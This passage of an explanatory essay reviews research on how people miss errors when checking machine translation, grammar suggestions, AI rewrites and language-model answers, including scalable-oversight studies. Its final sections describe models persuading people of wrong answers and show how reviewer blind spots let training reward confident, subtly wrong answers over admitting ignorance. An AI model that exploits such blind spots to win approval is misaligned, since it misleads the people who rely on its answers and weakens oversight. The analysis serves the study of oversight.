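These aids are also limited to people who know the source language. Someone who reads only the target language would have little use for a translation back into a language they don't know. Ki and colleagues note that such readers would need different aids, which their experiment did not test.

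### Training in recognising errors

Training could help bilingual reviewers who don't know what errors to expect. Kóbor and Szlávik (2024), in *Error Identification and Awareness in the Development of Post-editing Competence*, studied this with translation students at two Hungarian universities. They expected practice in detecting and identifying errors to make students more critical of machine translation and more likely to find the errors that needed correcting. They compared exercises from the beginning and end of one semester.

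These two expected effects differ, because more critical students may also change more correct passages. A good test would therefore include correct passages and count how often students change them before and after training. It would also need similar students who didn't do the exercises, because a semester of other translation classes could produce the same improvement.

People can also recognise an error without being able to classify it. When 17 students marked errors in a neural translation from English into German and then edited it, their most frequent error types resembled those in an expert's annotation. But the students used a wider variety of types and chose "other" more often, sometimes incorrectly, which suggests that they were unsure. Most thought the marking was useful for post-editing, but this is weak evidence that it helped them miss fewer errors, since the physicians also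 had more confidence in the aid that did worse on dangerous sentences.

A short course can't teach a physician enough Chinese to check discharge instructions, but it could teach more limited habits, such as comparing every number and name or sending certain kinds of text to a translator. Xiao and colleagues argue for this kind of education for the general public. Researchers have yet to test whether such habits reduce the number of bad translations people approve.

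### When the aid itself is wrong

Highlights, quality labels, back-translations and question tables all come from machines that make mistakes. A reviewer who uses one still has to judge a machine's output, and often lacks the same skill that made the aid necessary. How much the aid helps depends on what the reviewer does with the errors it finds and with those it misses:

c = r × a + (1 − r) × b

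As before, c is the correction rate. The aid flags a fraction r of the errors. The reviewer fixes a fraction a of the flagged errors and a fraction b of the unflagged ones.

Suppose a text has 20 errors and the aid flags 14 of them (70%). The hypothetical reviewers below differ only in how they use the aid.

| How the reviewer works | Flagged errors fixed | Unflagged errors fixed | Errors fixed out of 20 |
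|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | – | – | 12 (60%) |
| Uses the flags and still reads everything | 90% | 60% | 16.2 (81%) |
| Checks only the flagged passages | 90% | 0% | 12.6 (63%) |
| Checks only the flagged passages and often accepts them | 60% | 0% | 8.4 (42%) |

The aid is very useful to someone who still reads the whole text. For someone who checks only the flagged passages, it saves time but reduces errors only slightly, and only if they can fix nearly all the flagged ones. A more skilled reviewer has more to lose from checking only those passages. A translator who fixes 74% of errors unaided, like those at the Commission, would fix 14.8 of the 20 errors by reading the whole text, but 12.6 by checking only what is flagged.

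With Sarti and colleagues' trained model, post-editors changed 78% of flagged errors and 36% of unflagged ones. Using these figures, the formula gives a rate of 65% for an aid that flags 70% of errors. This is only an illustration, because the 36% figure comes from three errors and an edit is not always a correct fix, but it shows how the rate can fall below the share of errors flagged.

False alarms add to the problem. Suppose the 20 errors are in 20 of 500 passages, and the aid also flags 5% of the 480 correct ones. The reviewer gets 38 flags, of which 14 are real. A bilingual reviewer can tell which are real by checking the source. Somebody who can't read the translation would have to send all 38 passages to a translator. That is much cheaper than having the translator read all 500, and it would catch 14 errors if the translator missed none, but the other six would remain in passages nobody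 had checked.

Better machine translation makes the flags less trustworthy, even if the aid stays just as good. With only four errors in the 500 passages, the aid would flag about three of them along with 25 correct passages. A reviewer who found no error in nine out of ten flagged passages might soon ignore the flags. The aid may also get worse, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. In the web-form experiment, the F1 score for finding wrong words was 0.32 with the weakest Czech system and 0.14 with the best one. Popov and colleagues' checker showed that current software can do much better, but someone who doesn't know the language still can't tell which errors it missed.

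People may be able to learn from experience when a system is likely to fail. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. Users see a machine translation sentence by sentence and can accept each sentence or request a professional version, which reduces their reward. A question-answering program then uses the resulting text, so users can't make up for a bad translation with general knowledge. To do well, they have to request professional versions of the sentences where an error would change the answer. Somebody who can't read the original might learn that the system often gets names wrong, and request professional versions of sentences containing names even when the machine translation looks fine.

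## Do people miss errors in the same way when they check other AI output?

Spelling and grammar checkers also flag some errors, miss others and sometimes flag correct text. Their users can read the whole text and have often written it themselves. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues tested whether people still miss errors under these easier conditions. They had 65 students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it underlined. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on university admissions tests.

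With Word's checker on, students left fewer of the errors it underlined uncorrected, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups also introduced errors into more of the correct passages, and the stronger writers were no better at rejecting the checker's bad advice. The stronger writers found far more of the errors that Word missed than the weaker writers did when the checker was off, but with it on they left about twice as many of those errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers.

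The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the average number of errors the 33 undergraduates left. Without the checker, the stronger writers left 5 and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, the stronger writers left 16 and the weaker ones 17. These figures are rough, since each average covers only about eight students. They also can't be counts of the fifteen prepared passages alone, because two of the averages are above fifteen.

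The stronger writers clearly had the skill to find the unmarked errors, so the most likely explanation is that they stopped looking for them. The professional translators who worked with highlights showed little sign of this. Their job was to compare two texts, whereas the students may have assumed that sentences without underlining had already been checked.

A grammar checker's bad advice can also introduce a subtle error into a correct sentence. In "Multiple regression was run", Word underlined "regression" and suggested the plural. Anyone who accepted this then got a second suggestion to change "was" to "were". The resulting sentence, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but reports several statistical analyses instead of one.

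### Writers who accept a machine's rewrite

People who write in a second language now often ask a language model to improve whole sentences. Like the researchers who corrected French translations of their own abstracts, they know what they meant, but they may not know the language well enough to tell whether the new sentence still has that meaning.

In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024), 22 Korean university students wrote an email in English, for instance to ask about a grade. Their English ranged from elementary to upper intermediate. They could select any passage and get four rewrites from GPT-3, with five aids for choosing among them, including a score, an explanation and a Korean translation. The students asked for rewrites 258 times and accepted one 62% of the time.

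Students with elementary English looked at the score in 72% of their requests, compared with 19% for those at the upper intermediate level. One of the elementary-level students reasoned that "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do." But the score measured only whether a rewrite kept the meaning of the original while using different words, so a rewrite could score well and still be too casual for a professor.

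Students accepted a rewrite in 67% of cases when they used an aid and 45% when they didn't. Using the score or the explanation was associated with more acceptance, but using the Korean translation, the most used aid, was not. The score did not necessarily persuade students, since they may have consulted it because they already liked the suggestion. They may also have relied on the score to decide whether to accept a rewrite, but compared the translation with what they had meant.

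Native speakers compared 112 of the accepted rewrites with the students' originals. They judged the rewrite more fluent in 65% of comparisons and more polite in 67%. Nobody asked them whether the rewrite kept the student's meaning, so the study gives no miss rate. Some of the 15 people Kim and colleagues interviewed before designing the tool had worried about changes of meaning.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In a separate test with human writers, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the assigned question. *The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) studies a related loss in essays by Chinese students. It uses the term "pragmatic flattening" for rewriting that removes a writer's own ways of being polite or taking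 a position. A writer who judges the result by how good the English sounds will see an improvement and may miss the loss.

Other studies report similar acceptance rates. In Chen and Lou's *Navigating AI feedback in translation training* (2026), 78 translation students in China accepted 68.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's suggestions for their own translations. In *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, 45 computer science students argued with 22% of ChatGPT's comments on their essays and ignored another 16%, which leaves about 62%.

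An acceptance rate does not show how many errors people let through. If 80 of 100 suggestions were good, someone who accepted 68 could have accepted none of the bad ones or all 20. Chen and Lou found that postgraduates were more selective than undergraduates, but this doesn't mean the postgraduates judged better, since they may also have rejected more good suggestions.

The suggestions people reject are more informative. The computer science students rejected more comments on content than on form. They knew their own arguments well enough to defend them, but had less basis for disputing a point of English. Chen and Lou's students were most accepting with technical and news texts and least accepting with literary and tourism texts. One of their reasons for accepting a suggestion was that it settled a doubt. In *Bridging or broadening Gaps?*, 327 people in the United States could use AI-written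 text in a job application letter. Non-native writers of English preferred a version with simple vocabulary, while native writers tended to use a more advanced one. Perhaps the non-native writers avoided wording they couldn't judge, but the experiment did not test this.

### Asking the model about its own answers

People who check a model's factual answers often don't know the subject. This is a central problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest method, which is to let people question the model.

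The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and the other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with a language model as much as they liked and restart the conversation to see whether its answer changed.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
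|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, which seems to contradict the more pessimistic findings from translation. But the experiment was small, with five people for each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because they wanted to study people who needed the model. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which reviewers normally don't, although participants' accuracy hardly improved over time.

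Participants also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Some accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and questioned whether people were detecting the model's errors. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the errors, one might expect participants to have sent more messages when they ended up right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers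 to the rest.

The message counts alone are weak evidence for this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. A rough calculation gives the explanation more support. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 57% right, the same as the participants did without the model. If this person kept the answers they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, and the model was right on 57% of those, the total would be 76%. Participants scored 75.4% with the model, so they could have reached that score without spotting any of its errors.

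The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, almost five points below the participants' score of 76.8%. Here participants could check the model's answers against the story, and several asked it for a supporting quotation and then looked for it in the text. Message counts also had no reliable relationship with accuracy on these questions. The calculation probably overestimates the score from simple deference, because the model is likely to do worse on questions that people find hard, and people aren't always sure what they know. Still, the difference between the two tasks is what one would expect if a source text helps people catch errors.

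### When people know little and the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help much less. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right, then questioned a language model and estimated it again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the model each participant's four questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three correctly. The paper names two OpenAI models in describing this experiment, 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

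Participants began at 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and finished at 71%. They would have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's initial answers. On average, the model raised the odds they gave its initial answer about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but still tended to move towards the wrong ones.

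Recchia and colleagues counted 72 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong but the participant's final answer was right. That count and the overall accuracy of 71% give approximate figures for all four outcomes.

| | Participant ended right | Participant ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's initial answer was wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |
| Model's initial answer was right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |

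Participants corrected 37.5% of the model's errors (the correction rate, in post-editing terms) but replaced about 18% of its correct answers with wrong ones, so the number of errors rose from 192 to about 223. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would have corrected half of the errors but also replaced half of the correct answers with wrong ones.

Even the 37.5% figure overstates how many errors participants detected. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 12 others, the participant made an input mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's 192 errors, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from the model's replies. Some of the 103 spoiled answers may also have come from the model changing its answer during the conversation,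 so participants weren't necessarily to blame for all of them.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, which was 73% compared with 69% for the others. It did help when the model's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the model. Since the model was right three times out of four, this also made the probabilities they gave less accurate overall than those of people who had not seen the arguments.

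### When people can look things up

Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in a second experiment with 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from the 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer. For example, if they had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included looking up the two verbs, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" and "scream".

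Participants with these lists averaged 73% and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the lists did slightly but reliably worse than those without. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn $15 for each right answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

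Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, including in the second wave, despite the financial incentive. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. GPT-4's explanations usually contained several claims, some of which would be correct even if the conclusion was wrong. A participant who confirmed three such claims might reasonably, but mistakenly, feel surer about the conclusion.

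Another possible explanation is that online sources tend to mislead people on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. One could separate this from confirmation bias by looking at how people who never saw GPT-4's answers did on those questions. Ten other people researched all 48 questions without AI help, but Recchia and colleagues report only their overall accuracy, 73%.

The ten people's scores varied much more than those of people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the extra list, the standard deviation was just four percentage points, or about two questions. GPT-4 may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, as Word's checker held back the strong writers. But ten people are too few to establish this, and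 they were not assigned at random.

### Decisions and combined work

These results are fairly typical of experiments on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experimental studies published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. They did worse on decisions but better on tasks that involved creating content. The average loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it may not hold for newer systems.

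People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to start with, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may help explain why post-editing often works well for skilled translators, who know enough to reject a bad suggestion and who produce text as well as decide whether to accept it. Non-experts who can only approve or reject an answer lack that knowledge and don't produce any text themselves.

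The review compares average performance, which matters less in oversight if reviewers catch most of the dangerous errors, as the physicians with back-translations did.

### Where the comparison with translation holds

People seem to have similar difficulties checking translations, rewritten emails and legal answers. They have little reason to stop at a fluent error, and if they lack the knowledge to judge it, they tend to trust a system that is usually right. Seeing the machine's answer first can also prime people in other tasks, much as it can in post-editing. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, which found that people working with AI did worse when they saw its answer and reasoning before trying the problem themselves. Some of Bowman's participants asked for definitions and facts first, so that a wrong answer would not influence them.

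The main difference is that a translator has a source text. Someone who reads both languages can settle many doubts by comparing the translation with the source, and the remaining questions are mostly about terms or style. A person checking an answer about the law of evidence has no single document that covers everything the answer should say. The Commission's translators, who had the English in front of them, are therefore a poor guide to how many legal errors a layperson would catch. Reviewers who worked without the source are more comparable, because they too had to rely mainly on plausibility to judge whether a statement was true.

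Translation is a better model for checking summaries, meeting notes or answers based on a particular document, because there, too, a reviewer can compare the output with a source and look for omissions. The story questions in the 2022 experiment were of this kind, and they were the ones on which people did better than simple deference would predict.

Translation research may also understate the problem, because translation errors don't usually come with arguments to persuade the reader. A translation system that writes *Zinsen* for "interest" in a customs document doesn't explain why bank interest makes sense there, whereas a chat model asked about its answer will often give reasons, whether the answer is right or wrong. Bansal and others found that explanations tended to increase trust more than they should. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which a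 model had to argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. With stronger models, judges agreed with the argument more often and were right less often.

The model in that experiment had instructions to defend wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. Explanations can also help reviewers by giving them more claims to test. The successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment often found contradictions in what the model told them. This method would not expose an error the model repeated consistently. A wrong term used throughout a translation is hard to catch for a similar reason.

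Some fields have mechanical checks that translation lacks. A program can run tests on code or repeat a calculation. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so a reader no longer has to judge whether the argument is correct or only sounds convincing. Quality-estimation software for translation only predicts where errors are likely, so a good score from it is much weaker evidence that the text is correct.

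A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. This means comparing two versions of the same claim, one in ordinary mathematical language and one in code. If a condition is missing, the proof could be valid even though the statement is wrong. Likewise, a program can pass every test when the tests omit something the customer wanted. People may make far fewer errors when they check proofs and code with these tools, but translation research is still relevant to the comparison they have to make themselves.

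### What missed errors do to training

Developers also use people's judgements to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. An error they miss can therefore affect future answers as well as the one they approved.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when a reviewer approves its answer and 0 otherwise. Reviewers approve 95% of right answers, 40% of answers with a certain kind of subtle error, 5% of answers with obvious errors, and 20% of answers in which the model admits that it doesn't know.

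| Kind of answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 |
| Wrong, with a subtle error | 0.40 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.20 |
| Wrong, with an obvious error | 0.05 |

In 40% of cases, the fluent wrong answer gets exactly the same reward as a right one. Right answers still earn more on average, so training on these judgements would encourage accuracy where the model can achieve it. The trouble comes when it can't. If p is the probability that its answer is right and m is the share of subtle errors that reviewers miss, then:

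average reward for a fluent answer = 0.95p + m(1 − p)

With m = 0.40, a fluent answer earns at least 0.40 even when the model has no chance of being right. That is twice the reward for admitting ignorance, so training would always favour a confident guess. With m = 0.10, admitting ignorance would earn more whenever the model had less than about a 12% chance of being right. Reviewers could also change the result by approving honest admissions more often.

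The same approval rates change the mix of errors that remain. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, 100 have a subtle error and 100 have an obvious one, reviewers would approve 760 of the right answers, 40 of those with subtle errors and 5 of those with obvious errors. The share of wrong answers would fall from 20% to under 6%, but subtle errors would make up 40 of the 45 wrong answers, or 89%, compared with half before. A model trained on the approved answers would have far fewer errors in its training data, but nearly all of them would be the kind that reviewers struggle to catch.

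Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers instead. Suppose a reviewer compares a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and misses the error 40% of the time. If they pick at random when they miss it, they choose the wrong answer 20% of the time. If they instead pick the wrong answer each time because it reads better, they choose it 40% of the time. The crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study rated machine translations about as highly as the best human ones, so their ratings would have been a similarly poor signal for training.

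The 40% figure is invented, but it isn't extreme. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants agreed with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. If each agreement had given the model a reward of 1, right answers would have received only 0.195 more on average than wrong ones. The researchers did not use these judgements as rewards, and developers may have better reviewers. But when people know almost nothing about a subject, their approval can be a weak sign that an answer is right.

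It also matters whether different reviewers miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, a wrong answer has a 6.4% chance of getting past all of them. If they all miss the same 40% because they lack the same knowledge, the chance remains 40%. Answers with those errors get the full reward every time, and training can make them more common. Any German reader who knows no English would approve *Zinsen* in the customs heading, so adding more such readers would not catch the error.

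Bowman and colleagues' results suggest that people can also miss the same errors as each other in other tasks. Combining the answers of four people who used the model raised accuracy on the story questions from 76.8% to 86.0%, but on the exam questions only from 75.4% to 78.0%. Participants could check the model's answers against the stories, so they probably made different mistakes. On the exam questions, they may more often have accepted the same wrong answer from the model. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

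Hiring more reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would do little to catch such errors. A developer could instead mix answers with planted errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, as translation researchers do, and measure how often reviewers miss each kind of error before using their approvals as rewards. The developer would need someone who can recognise these errors.
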